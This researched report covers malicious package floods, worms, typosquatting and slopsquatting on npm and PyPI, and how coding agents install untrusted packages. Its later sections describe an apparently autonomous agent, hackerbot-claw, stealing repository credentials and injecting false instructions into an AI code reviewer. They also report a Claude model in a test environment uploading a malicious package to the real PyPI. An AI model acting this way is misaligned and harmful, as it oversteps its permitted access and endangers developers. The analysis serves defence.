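PyPI's flood of 2025 didn't contain any code at all. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) reconstructs the preparations. Someone created one account on 9 June, complete with two-factor login, then 46 more in three hours on 11 June and 207 more in four hours on 24 June. Between 26 June and 11 July these accounts published 1,525 empty projects, about six each. On the busiest day they published 740, more than PyPI's usual intake from everybody else. (Sonatype's figures for 2025 imply an average of about 590 new PyPI projects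 a day.)

PyPI's administrators heard about the flood of empty projects on 8 July, twelve days after it began, from a user whose AI model had recommended one of the names. They removed all the projects, disabled the accounts and stopped accepting addresses from the accounts' email provider. PyPI says this "wasn't a case of malware", though it confused users and may have been a rehearsal. None of the owners had added malicious code, but an empty project can become dangerous if its owner does so later. OpenSourceMalware reports that attackers increasingly begin with harmless versions to avoid detection.

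The Flooding Dropper campaign of August 2026 did carry malware. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 components, while Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 865 artifacts from 789 packages. Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026) reports that the attackers published nearly 800 packages within 48 hours. When a developer installed or imported one, it fetched a second program suited to Windows, macOS or Linux, which kept running after the installation finished. According to Loupia, the victim ended up with a remote-control tool and a data-stealing tool. Sonatype advises treating any computer that installed one of the packages as compromised.

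The attackers spread the packages over many disposable accounts, with a handful on each, and varied the code slightly between packages. Removing one account therefore did little, and npm might have to find and review each package separately. But the flood was short. OpenSourceMalware reported the first package on 5 August, and Socket records no activity after that date. This was the most dangerous of the three floods, but its effect is the hardest to judge because Sonatype gives no number of downloads or victims.

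ClawHub presents the same difficulty. It is a registry of skills, add-ons that give the AI agent OpenClaw new abilities, and it opened in January 2026. By 22 February the researcher Paul McCarty had found 386 malicious skills there, and OpenSourceMalware later analyzed 707. Most of the malware was crude. Its targets were more unusual:

- 32% of the skills were aimed at people interested in cryptocurrency or finance.
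- 19% were aimed at people working in social media or marketing.
- 17% imitated command-line tools.
- 16% imitated productivity tools such as email.
- 12% were aimed at developers.

OpenSourceMalware could not classify the other 4%. It notes that marketing staff also have passwords worth stealing, and that security teams often monitor them less closely than they do engineers. Publishing hundreds of skills let attackers target many kinds of victim at once, and they may have benefited from a new registry where few honest publishers had built a reputation. The analysis shows whom the attackers targeted, but it does not measure how many people fell victim.

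### How a few hijacked packages reach more people

On 4 August 2026, the day before researchers noticed Flooding Dropper, attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a popular library for storing data. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes ChainDrop, the worm (a program that spreads by itself) that they planted. It searched each infected machine for credentials. If it found one that could publish to npm without a second login check, it copied itself into every package the victim could publish. It soon reached more than 400 packages, about half as many as Flooding Dropper, but the keyv maintainer's packages alone had more than 1.3 billion downloads a month, including over 600 million for keyv itself.

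A worm like this also produces malicious packages in volume, and here a higher count probably does mean more victims, because the packages it infects already have users, while a new package starts with none. The 2025 worm Shai-Hulud compromised more than 1,000 npm packages in two waves. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the wider campaign exposed an estimated 25,000 GitHub repositories.

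Earlier takeovers needed even fewer packages. In September 2025, attackers used a phishing message to take over the npm account of Josh Junon, who helped maintain debug, chalk and other small libraries. ReversingLabs says the packages they altered included five of the ten most widely used on npm. According to research by the security company Wiz, cited in AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026), the attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. That is much better evidence of reach than a package's popularity, although an affected environment may not have lost any data or money.

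The axios attack of 30 March 2026 likewise began with one maintainer's account. The attacker left axios's own code alone and added a malicious package to its dependencies, so anyone who installed the new version also got malware that allowed remote control of their machine. People and automated systems normally download axios about 645,000 times an hour. Yet the attack would have added only a few packages to any tracker's total, and Sonatype's count for that quarter was its lowest since the previous summer.

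Sonatype's figures for that quarter allow a rough test of whether volume matters. The company sells a filter that stops customers from downloading packages it knows to be malicious. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of new malicious packages fell by 94%, but the number of attacks the filter blocked rose by 13%, from 120,612 to 136,107. Sonatype may have gained customers, and some of the blocked packages may have been old, so the comparison proves little by itself. Still, if most of the new packages in late 2025 had been reaching developers, blocked attacks should have dropped sharply when the number of new packages fell.

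Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm released in 2026 by the criminal group TeamPCP, shows how much a single victim can matter. On 29 April, it used stolen publishing credentials to infect four packages for building business software. In the week of 11 May, it spread to 172 more, including the popular TanStack. According to OpenSourceMalware, access to TanStack then let the group compromise an editor extension used by a GitHub employee, which exposed 5,000 private repositories. A download count would include that employee once or not at all, because the infection came through the extension.

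An attacker who takes over a package gains its existing users, who may be few. On 1 June the same campaign hit at least 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts their combined downloads at about 80,000 a week, an average of 2,500 each. The North Korean group that Amazon suspects of the debug, chalk and axios attacks also seems to have practised in March 2025 on typo-crypto, a package with few downloads.

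### What downloads can and cannot show

Databricks has the most direct comparison of hijacked packages with packages created by attackers. Hijacked packages made up 7% of its sample, or about 380, but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, so the average hijacked package had at least 1,300 times as many downloads as the average attacker-created one. This is strong evidence that popularity is very unevenly distributed, but weaker evidence of how many victims there were.

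The problem is that Databricks recorded each package's monthly downloads at the time of the scan, so a hijacked package's figure includes everybody who downloaded a clean version that month. For a package that an attacker created, every version may be malicious. Suppose that hijacked packages had exactly 99% of all downloads, that each malicious version was available for three hours in a 30-day month, and that downloads were spread evenly over the month. Only one in 240 downloads of the hijacked packages would have been malicious, and those packages would account for 29% of malicious downloads. If they had 99.9% of all downloads, they would account for 81% of malicious ones.

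Whether hijacked packages as a group have more malicious downloads than new ones therefore depends on the exact figure behind "more than 99%". Even in the case that reduces the hijacked packages' share to 29%, an average hijacked package would still have about five times as many malicious downloads as a new one. That ratio would be lower if many users stayed on older versions of the hijacked packages.

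Download counts for new packages also need correcting, because some downloads involve no potential victim. Mirrors, which are copies of a registry, download packages automatically, and security scanners download them for inspection. OpenSourceMalware found that some packages from Stardrop, a flood of more than 320 in April 2026, remained on Chinese and European mirrors after npm had removed them. daily.dev (2026), summarizing a report by the software company JFrog, gives just over 2 million downloads for 171,592 malicious packages in 2025. If both numbers describe the same packages, they averaged about 12 downloads each, many of which could have come from mirrors and scanners.

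Even a genuine download may not correspond to a person. Many companies automatically rebuild and test their software after every change, and each build may download every dependency again. In Sonatype's data for Maven Central, the main registry for Java, the three largest cloud providers accounted for 86% of downloads. Sonatype treats downloads as a record of what build systems fetch, not a count of users. Downloads can also understate the number of developers exposed, because a company that keeps its own store of packages may download a malicious version once and pass it on to hundreds of developers.

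ChainDrop's 1.3 billion downloads are a sum over several packages, so if one package depends on another, a single installation adds to both totals. The sum shows that the packages were popular, but it is not a count of machines, and most of the downloads took place before the attack.

Attackers may also inflate download counts themselves, since a popular package looks safer. That makes the best apparent counterexample to the pattern so far hard to interpret. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that one malicious package had logged millions of downloads. If developers made most of those downloads, an attacker can sometimes reach as many people without a flood of packages or a famous one, but if a script made them, the count doesn't show how many victims there were.

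Malicious code can be installed without ever running. The malware in typo-crypto ran only when it received a particular kind of input, so most of the few people who installed it may not have been harmed.

### When volume could still matter

Small campaigns sometimes gain many downloads by going undetected for a long time. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. They averaged 5,000 downloads each, about 400 times JFrog's apparent average. Flooding Dropper had a hundred times as many packages, but researchers noticed it almost immediately. Publishing in bulk creates patterns in names, timing and code that make a campaign easier to spot, so its packages stay available for less time. These eight packages are an extreme case, though, and small campaigns that registries catch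 on the first day rarely make the news.

A flood of malicious packages may do serious damage with few victims if one of them maintains a popular package. Stolen credentials can turn an attack that took little effort into a takeover, as happened with the worms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one victim in 1,000 can publish a popular package. A flood that infects 50 people then has a 5% chance of infecting at least one such maintainer, and a flood that infects 500 has a 39% chance. Floods can therefore matter even if the average package infects almost nobody, but the risk grows only if the extra packages cause extra infections. Most large takeovers whose origin is known began when attackers deceived a maintainer or stole a credential through another compromised tool, not with a package from a flood.

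### The missing figure

The number of confirmed infections per malicious package would largely settle whether more packages mean more victims, but hardly anyone publishes it. Registries could help by releasing the number of downloads of each malicious version while it was available, excluding known mirrors and scanners. PyPI did something close to this after the LiteLLM takeover. Investigators who gain control of an attacker's servers could count the machines that contact them, which would show where the code ran. The estimate of 25,000 repositories for the Shai-Hulud campaign was possible partly because the worm made stolen private repositories public. Most attackers and victims reveal less. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* (2026) analyzed more than 400 incidents from the first seven months of 2026 and notes that most organizations still do not disclose what a breach cost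 them.

With such data, researchers could compare floods of different sizes. Suppose a flood of 80 packages infects 40 machines. If infections rise in proportion to the number of packages, which is the assumption behind the attackers' case, a similar flood of 800 should infect about 400. But it might infect only 45 if the limit is the number of people who make a mistake the packages can exploit, because most of the additional packages would have names that nobody types or would compete for the same few victims. Researchers would have to count each campaign once and separate new packages from hijacked ones, since a single successful worm could otherwise outweigh every flood in the sample.

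## Whether misspelled and invented package names catch users

Typosquatting relies on people getting package names wrong, while slopsquatting relies on AI models inventing names that don't exist. Attackers can now publish packages under thousands of deceptive names with little effort, but they benefit only if enough people or coding agents install them.

### Misspelled names

Users have long misspelled package names often enough for attackers to exploit. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that in 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, a master's student at the University of Hamburg, counted 45,334 installations of misspelled packages on PyPI, npm and RubyGems in two weeks. By 2023, Neupane and colleagues had catalogued thousands of misspelling attacks on PyPI and npm, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026).

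Users still make these mistakes. PyPI still carries a retired placeholder under the informal name of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The placeholder warns users to install the real package, yet Bagmar and Saraf found that it had 1.77 million downloads in 30 days in mid-2026. Another name on PyPI, which swaps two letters of a popular library's name, appears in more than 960 public files that list a project's dependencies. Once a wrong name is in such a file, every automatic build that uses the file can download the wrong package again, so one person's mistake can produce downloads for years.

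Look-alike names are easy to find, but few are attacks. Early researchers compared pairs of names by counting how many letters they would have to change to turn one into the other. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) applied this method to npm and reports that 71% of five-letter names closely resembled another name, compared with 16% of ten-letter names. The researchers then inspected suspicious pairs by hand and judged most of them, 89 pairs, to be harmless. Some of these packages did similar jobs, some were honest copies, and some had similar names by chance. The researchers also found at least one clear imitation, whose publisher had altered its metadata to match the original's.

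Later tools also considered popularity. TypoGard, from the work behind *SpellBound* (2020), warned users before they installed a little-known package with a name like a popular one. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) gives its accuracy as 99.4% and credits it with finding a previously unknown imitation of lodash, a popular JavaScript library. But a tool can be highly accurate and still raise mostly false alarms when nearly every name is harmless. If one name in 1,000 is an attack, a tool that is wrong 0.6% of the time raises about six false alarms for each real attack.

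### Checking names when someone creates a project

A registry can make the same comparison before anyone installs the package. npm adopted rules for new names in December 2017, but the 2019 study still found nothing to stop an outsider from registering a name close to a very popular one. PyPI (2025) announced in its review of the year that it now automatically flags possible typosquatting when someone creates a project.

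PyPI gave no figures for false alarms, but Bagmar and Saraf ran similar name and source checks on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages and wrongly flagged five, each one letter away from another real package. At that rate, PyPI's 700 to 800 new projects a day would produce roughly four false alarms, few enough for a person to review. The true number is probably higher, because newcomers have to choose names when most of the obvious ones are taken. If the registry refused names this close to existing ones, as the 2021 survey suggested, honest developers would have to rename their projects.

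### How often models invent package names

Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). How often models invent package names depends partly on how researchers prompt them. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes induced inventions, where the request names a nonexistent package, from natural ones, where the model makes up the name itself. Natural inventions matter more for ordinary users, who rarely ask for a fictional package.

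Spracklen and colleagues made the standard early measurement, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. When the researchers ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026). An attacker can therefore prompt a model repeatedly, note which invented names recur and register them.

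The average across the 16 models was 19.7%, and people still quote it as if it were current. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) used it for its headline in August 2026. Churilov's replication suggests that the rate for leading models is now about a quarter as high.

Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same 39,969 programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. About half of the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. Churilov counted a name as invented only if two separate lookups failed to find it on the live registry and failed again at least 12 hours later. A name still counted as invented if a package with that name appeared after the model gave its answer.

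| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented name | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention but the best rate per answer because nearly a third of its answers contained no usable code. Open models were outliers in 2024, but DeepSeek's model, the only one of the five with open weights, is not. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier result. They also invented about twice as many names per mention on questions written by a model as on questions from Stack Overflow.

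These rates are about a fifth lower than those in earlier versions of Churilov's paper. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package often differs from the name a user types to install it, and Churilov had counted some correct loading names as inventions. The new rates may still be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them. They may also be too high for agents that can look packages up, which Churilov did not test and which might invent fewer names.

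### A few invented names account for much of the risk

The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study but accounted for 42% of the mentions of invented names. Each shared name came up 26 times on average, compared with fewer than twice for each of the others. An attacker who registered all 2,282 would publish 22 times as many packages as one who registered only the shared 104, but models would mention the larger set only 2.4 times as often. Mass production therefore brings sharply diminishing returns, at least for slopsquatting. A careful attacker would pay for a survey like Churilov's, which cost about $1,160, and register a few dozen names.

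Defenders can exploit the same concentration, because a short list is easy to block. Churilov sent an earlier version of the shared list to PyPI's security team, which replied that its banned names and rules on spelling variants left only 41 of the more than 100 Python names available for outsiders to register. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Checks for typosquatting may also help, because 54 of the 104 shared names are one letter away from an existing package, although Churchill argues that such checks have no genuine package to compare an invented name with.

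Smaller models that developers run on their own computers may invent package names more often. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a small Llama model on 300 Python requests, with a larger Llama model as a fallback and a detector checking every package. After retries, the detector still flagged at least one package in 24% of cases. That rate is not comparable with Churilov's because 105 of the requests were deliberate attempts to trick the model. The smaller model never gave up on routine data-engineering tasks, and it refused six of ten requests that directly named a fictional package.

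Raj and Sahu's most surprising claim is that half of the 179 names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as "squats or low-quality lookalikes". But they had not inspected each package, and their detector relied mainly on whether PyPI listed a maintainer and a GitHub link. They concede that the maintainer field is almost always empty for outsiders, so the detector may wrongly flag small, legitimate projects. One of the flagged names belongs to a Mozilla project. The result shows that a wrong name can already exist on PyPI, but not that attackers own half of the names that local models get wrong.

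### Whether anyone registers the invented names

On 30 April 2026, a day after the private disclosure to PyPI and Socket, Churilov published the full list of shared names by mistake. It stayed public until 7 November. The mistake allows a partial test of whether attackers watch for such lists. If they do, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

For the comparison, Churilov used names that exactly four of the five models had invented, and matched the two groups by length and by how often the models mentioned them. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5). At that confidence level, the result rules out publication raising the share of registered names by more than 2.5 points, but not by a smaller amount. For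 example, if 1% of names would have been registered without publication, a tripling to 3% would still be consistent with the interval.

There are other reasons not to conclude that publishing such lists is safe. Churilov knows of only 20 downloads of the archived list and one public copy, so few attackers may have seen it. Registry rules also blocked anyone from registering many of the published names. A well-publicized list of names that are still available could have a very different effect.

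Across the whole study, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. One package carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Some of their owners may be researchers reserving names, or developers who happened to choose the same plausible name that a model had generated. To separate these explanations, someone would have to track equally plausible names that no model had generated.

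Models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware, which the registries had removed before the study. Churilov considers these names natural targets for slopsquatting. AI may have played no part in the original attacks, since an attacker and a model can both come up with the same likely misspelling.

### From an opening to actual victims

Several researchers have shown that people and agents will install a package under an invented name. Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under one such name, and it drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido. This is the best result for any invented name, but it owes much to Alibaba, which had copied the mistaken installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects.

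*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a result that may be more typical. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered an npm package name that a model had apparently made by combining two real ones. Instructions for AI agents had spread the name to 237 GitHub repositories, nearly all of them copies of one original. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to mirrors and security scanners, and then between one and four a day, which Eriksen thinks came from agents following the instructions. The LiteLLM takeover, by comparison, produced about 47,000 downloads an hour.

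*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports another demonstration, in which researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants. All three demonstrations show a way to attack users, but none harmed anyone.

Real malware has also used such names. PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 malicious npm packages, stole developers' credentials. It began in August 2025, and 80 of its packages were still live when the security company Koi discovered it in October. The attackers chose names to exploit AI's invention of package names, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*. The packages had more than 86,000 downloads, or about 680 each. Eriksen estimates that mirrors and scanners usually download a package 60 to 100 times on its first day, which would explain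 only 8,000 to 13,000 of the downloads. PhantomRaven therefore probably caught users, but the total doesn't show how many installs came from AI suggestions and how many from ordinary human mistakes.

The evidence from the other cases is weaker. Churchill describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn who nearly installed malware that a coding agent had recommended, but stopped after seeing that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) points to a malicious npm package whose name models suggest in place of a real one. The package still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, which Xygeni treats as a sign that users were still falling victim to it. But npm had already put the package under a security hold, so the downloads came from people and machines repeating the mistake and were not new infections. Loupia reports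 that Flooding Dropper also exploited invented names, and a model recommended at least one name from the 2025 flood of empty packages on PyPI.

### When an agent installs packages without a person checking

A developer who types an installation command has a chance to notice that something looks wrong, but a coding agent can read a project's instructions and install everything in them without pausing. Bagmar and Saraf tested coding agents by hiding attacks in the setup instructions of otherwise normal projects. They used nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and decides when to ask for permission.

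The agents usually spotted misspelled or confusable names, trying to install the wrong package in 91 of 1,080 attempts, about 8%. They corrected nearly every obvious misspelling, and most of the failures involved names that differed from the real one only by a hyphen or a dot. The coding tool Cursor, set to choose its model automatically, accounted for 46 of the 91 failures. Claude Opus 4.8 made none of these mistakes in either harness that ran it.

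In 68 of the 91 failures, the agent noticed and reported the problem after starting the installation. An install script could already have run by then, even though the report might reassure someone reading the log.

Bagmar and Saraf suggest that typosquatting, long among the most effective tricks against people, is the least effective against agents because models have memorized the correct names. They didn't test human developers for comparison, so this remains a reasonable guess. They also found that agents did not invent names when they had a project to work from. In a control test, the code used a well-known library that the instructions didn't name, and all seven models identified the right package every time. However, that test used a single project and a popular library, while Churilov's questions covered far more obscure subjects.

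Agents did much worse when the instructions gave a suspicious package source instead of a suspicious package name. Most combinations followed instructions in the project's files to install packages from an unfamiliar server. Agents seem to trust a project's documentation even though they distrust odd spellings.

This trust has already led agents inside large companies to run strangers' code. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers examined 8,265 files that companies publish on their websites for AI systems to read, and found that 120 referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and put up harmless test packages. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one, and a few dozen more followed. According to the researchers' records,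 coding agents had started some of the installations.

An AI model has also carried out this kind of attack. According to the security company Sophos, Anthropic's model Claude was working in a test environment when it found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI. In the hour or so before its removal, the package reached 15 systems outside the test, including a security company's scanner. That is a small number, but the attack needed no advertising or popular maintainer, only a package name that a document had already told people to use.

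### What checking a name can catch

The simplest precaution is to look a name up on the registry before installing it. In *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, Rubino gave ten models 30 package names that models were known to invent. The models accepted 0% to 87% of the names unaided, and 0% to 3% when they could consult a live registry service. Rubino was testing his own product. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking even earlier, by preventing a model from writing any package name that is not on an approved list.

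Both methods catch a wrong name only while it is unregistered and therefore harmless. Once an attacker registers the name, it exists, and both methods let it through. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives four example names from Raj and Sahu's paper, all of which exist on PyPI. One belongs to an unrelated tool last updated in 2012, so a user who relied on the lookup would install the wrong package and think it had passed the check.

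A better check tests whether the package is the one the user meant. Bagmar and Saraf built one that interrupts an installation command and examines the package's age, source, known security holes and the spelling of its name. It stopped 10 of the 11 attacks they tried. It missed a real but unrelated package that an error message recommended, though the models themselves flagged that one as suspicious every time. The result is promising, but they designed the check with these attacks in mind and did not test it against someone trying to evade it.

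The check also has to cover every installation. *YUL* (2026), which describes a tool for stopping agents from choosing outdated versions, notes that agents often write a dependency directly into a project file. No installation command appears then, and a later automatic build may fetch the package on another machine. The tool therefore checks the file as the agent writes it. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge the same gap and recommend examining the final set of packages rather than the text of the command.

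An agent can check a package's age and popularity in a second, and those checks would have exposed the package at Softjourn. But every legitimate package starts out new and unpopular, and Raj and Sahu expect their detector to treat such packages as suspicious for months. A company can accept that delay more easily than a registry can, since it needs only a small share of the registry's packages. None of these checks helps against an account takeover, because the package is the one the user meant to install.

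## What AI has added to known attacks

Taking over a trusted package requires more skill than publishing packages in bulk, because the attacker has to get past the people and automated checks that protect the project. A programmer could have written the script behind the tea.xyz flood long before chatbots existed. AI has therefore added something to an attack only if the attacker used it to do what an ordinary script could not, such as adapt to an unfamiliar project or learn from a failed attempt.

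### How analysts tell that an attacker used AI

Attackers rarely say which tools they used, so analysts must infer them. Speed is the weakest sign of AI use, because a fast campaign is almost certainly automated but need not involve AI. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* lists speed among three reasons for thinking that AI was behind prt-scan, an early 2026 campaign against GitHub projects. Wiz puts the campaign's sustained pace at about seven attempts an hour, although its count of 475 attempts in 26 hours comes to 18 an hour. Both rates are far below that of the tea.xyz script, which published more than 500 packages an hour.

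Wiz's other two reasons are that prt-scan's code suited each target's programming language and testing tools, and that it followed the style of the surrounding project. These are better evidence, but a script can also check a project's files and choose a template, and a few templates would cover the most common languages. The evidence is strong only when the code responds to something that no template would cover.

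Model output left in a file by accident is strong evidence that an attacker used AI. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a malicious npm package whose documentation still contained a generated question about whether to disguise the documentation too. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes an attack program that included a severity score, apparently hallucinated by a model, for the flaw it exploited. Such leftovers show that a model wrote part of a file, but not that the attacker needed it. They also expose only careless attackers, because anyone who reads the file before publishing it can delete them. Neat, explanatory comments are weaker evidence, since honest programmers also write them and many now use AI.

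Companies that run AI models have the best evidence of how attackers use them, because they can see what their customers asked for. However, each company sees only its own service, and nobody sees what an attacker does with an open model on a private computer. The companies also choose which cases to publish.

These methods are biased in opposite directions, because searching for leftover text mostly finds clumsy attackers, while AI companies tend to publish impressive cases.

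### Five hundred attempts by one attacker

A stranger who wants to change a project on GitHub opens a pull request, and GitHub can test the proposed change automatically before a maintainer looks at it. Some projects had mistakenly let these tests run a stranger's code with access to the project's credentials. The attacker behind prt-scan searched for such projects and opened pull requests containing code that stole any credentials it could access. If those included an npm publishing token, the attacker could release malicious versions of the project's packages.

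Charlie Eriksen, the researcher who had tested an invented npm name in January, reported the campaign on 2 April 2026. Wiz traced it back to 11 March and attributed six accounts to the same attacker. The first two accounts opened 57 pull requests in less than a week. After a 12-day gap, a third opened 11 in 37 minutes. These early waves used crude code. In April the attacker began fitting the code to each project, and Wiz considers this later code AI-written. The last account opened more than 475 pull requests in 26 hours, starting two minutes after the attacker created it.

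The attacker opened well over 500 pull requests. Wiz analyzed more than 450 attempts and found that under 10% succeeded. Most of the successes were against small hobby projects and exposed only temporary credentials. But Wiz confirmed the theft of keys for three cloud services, and the attacker compromised two npm packages with the same maintainer, across 106 versions. Those versions may have reached few people because they were numbered like test builds, which an installer following an ordinary version range would skip.

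Several better-known targets blocked the attack, including the error-tracking service Sentry, the search software OpenSearch and the Linux distribution NixOS. Some required a maintainer to approve a newcomer's pull request before any tests ran. Others limited who could start the tests or which changes would trigger them. None of these safeguards depends on recognising malicious code, so better-written code would not have got past them.

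The attacker also made basic mistakes. Parts of the attack needed permissions that the stolen credentials didn't normally have, and one pull request added a Rust-only file to a Python project. Wiz concludes that the campaign showed "automation, not understanding".

Even so, Wiz considers the outcome serious because a 10% success rate over about 500 attempts means "dozens of successful compromises". The true rate was below 10%, but even 5% would mean 25 compromises. However, a temporary credential from a hobby project counts as much in this total as a lasting key to a company's cloud account. AI probably let one person attack projects in several programming languages within a day or so, but it didn't supply the knowledge of GitHub's permissions that would have made the attempts more effective.

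### Fewer targets and more damage

A month earlier, an account called hackerbot-claw had exploited similar mistakes with much more success. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, followed its activity from 21 February to 2 March. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. It opened at least 12 pull requests against at least seven repositories, including ones belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog.

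Sources disagree about how many of these attacks worked. Sharma says in one place that the account ran its code in at least four of the seven repositories, and in another that it was at least six. Wiz counts seven successful attacks, which looks too high because at least one of the seven known targets resisted the attack. The evidence for some successes is also indirect, such as a step that took over two minutes when it should have taken milliseconds. Four out of seven would still be a far higher success rate than prt-scan's, but Sharma's figure counts targets while Wiz's counts attempts, and Sharma's list would omit failed attacks that nobody noticed.

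The worst damage was to Trivy, a security scanner that thousands of organizations use when they build software. This attack did more harm than most of prt-scan's successes put together. The attacker stole an access token and used it 19 minutes later to change the repository directly. The attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension. According to Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, people who had installed the scanner through a package manager should not have been affected.

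Another target was awesome-go, a popular list of software written in the Go language. The account made six attempts within 18 hours. The first four failed, but it changed its approach each time, and the fifth and sixth succeeded. Adapting this way would have been difficult for an ordinary script, though a person could have made the changes between attempts. The main evidence that the agent worked alone is the account's description of itself.

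hackerbot-claw also tried to deceive another AI. One project used a Claude model to review pull requests, and the attacker replaced the project's instructions to the reviewer with instructions to make unauthorized changes and post a false approval. The reviewer recognised the deception, refused and warned the maintainers. It did so again when the attacker tried a subtler version, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. The project had also limited the reviewer's tools, so the reviewer couldn't have altered the code even if the deception had worked. Two refusals are encouraging, but they are too few to show how often such attacks fail.

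AI alone cannot explain why hackerbot-claw did better than prt-scan, since both apparently used AI. According to its own documentation, hackerbot-claw checked that a project was vulnerable before attacking, and it used five methods. The attacker behind prt-scan sent much the same attack to hundreds of projects without checking whether it could work.

### An experienced group that writes malware with AI

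The malicious package with the leftover question belonged to PromptMink, a campaign that ReversingLabs followed for seven months from September 2025. Its researcher Pezo counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, because the servers, the cryptocurrency targets and the long development of a single package match the group's earlier work.

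The campaign used packages that offered genuine cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware themselves, but depended on other packages that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the group published the same code under a new name that day and made the harmless-looking package depend on it. The replacement kept the campaign going and required no AI.

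AI probably helped more with rewriting the malware. By March 2026 the group had produced versions in JavaScript, Python and Rust, and the Rust version went from a trial package to the campaign's main package in about a week. Experienced programmers can do this without AI, but switching languages usually slows them down. The group was still careless. One new version was 85 megabytes, up from about 5 kilobytes, which made it conspicuous, and the group accidentally published readable, fully commented copies of its code.

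Pezo argues that the packages' persuasive documentation was meant for AI coding agents and deceived them more successfully than it deceived people. The evidence is two cases. In January 2026 an agent on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, described using one of the harmless-looking packages to create a cryptocurrency. On 28 February a change co-authored by Claude Opus added the same package to a cryptocurrency trading program, which exposed its users' wallets. But agents often leave public records of what they install, while people seldom do, so ReversingLabs may have found the victims who were easiest to trace. Two known uses are also very few for 60 packages, though many more may have gone unrecorded.

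### What Amazon saw and what it expects

AWS made broader claims in July 2026, some about attacks it had seen and others about what attackers could do or might do next. It had seen attackers divide a malicious program among several packages that each looked harmless, maintain useful packages for weeks or months before misusing them, and write malware that stays inactive when it detects a testing environment. AWS does not attribute any of these methods to AI, and the XZ Utils attacker spent years earning trust with no known help from AI.

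AWS says that many malicious packages used to be recognizable by broken language, thin documentation or copied code, and that AI removes many of these signs. Most of its passage on generative AI is about what has become possible, including a warning that attackers "can now produce" polished code and fake developers. The warning is plausible, and PromptMink is a partial example, but AWS doesn't count or name any such packages. It also doesn't say whether AI helped the attackers deceive the axios maintainer.

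AWS also predicts that attackers will increasingly hide text in packages to make AI scanners classify malicious code as safe. The prediction is reasonable because hackerbot-claw had already tried something similar on an AI reviewer, but AWS doesn't report a case in which hidden text got malware past a scanner.

### Studies of attackers who use AI

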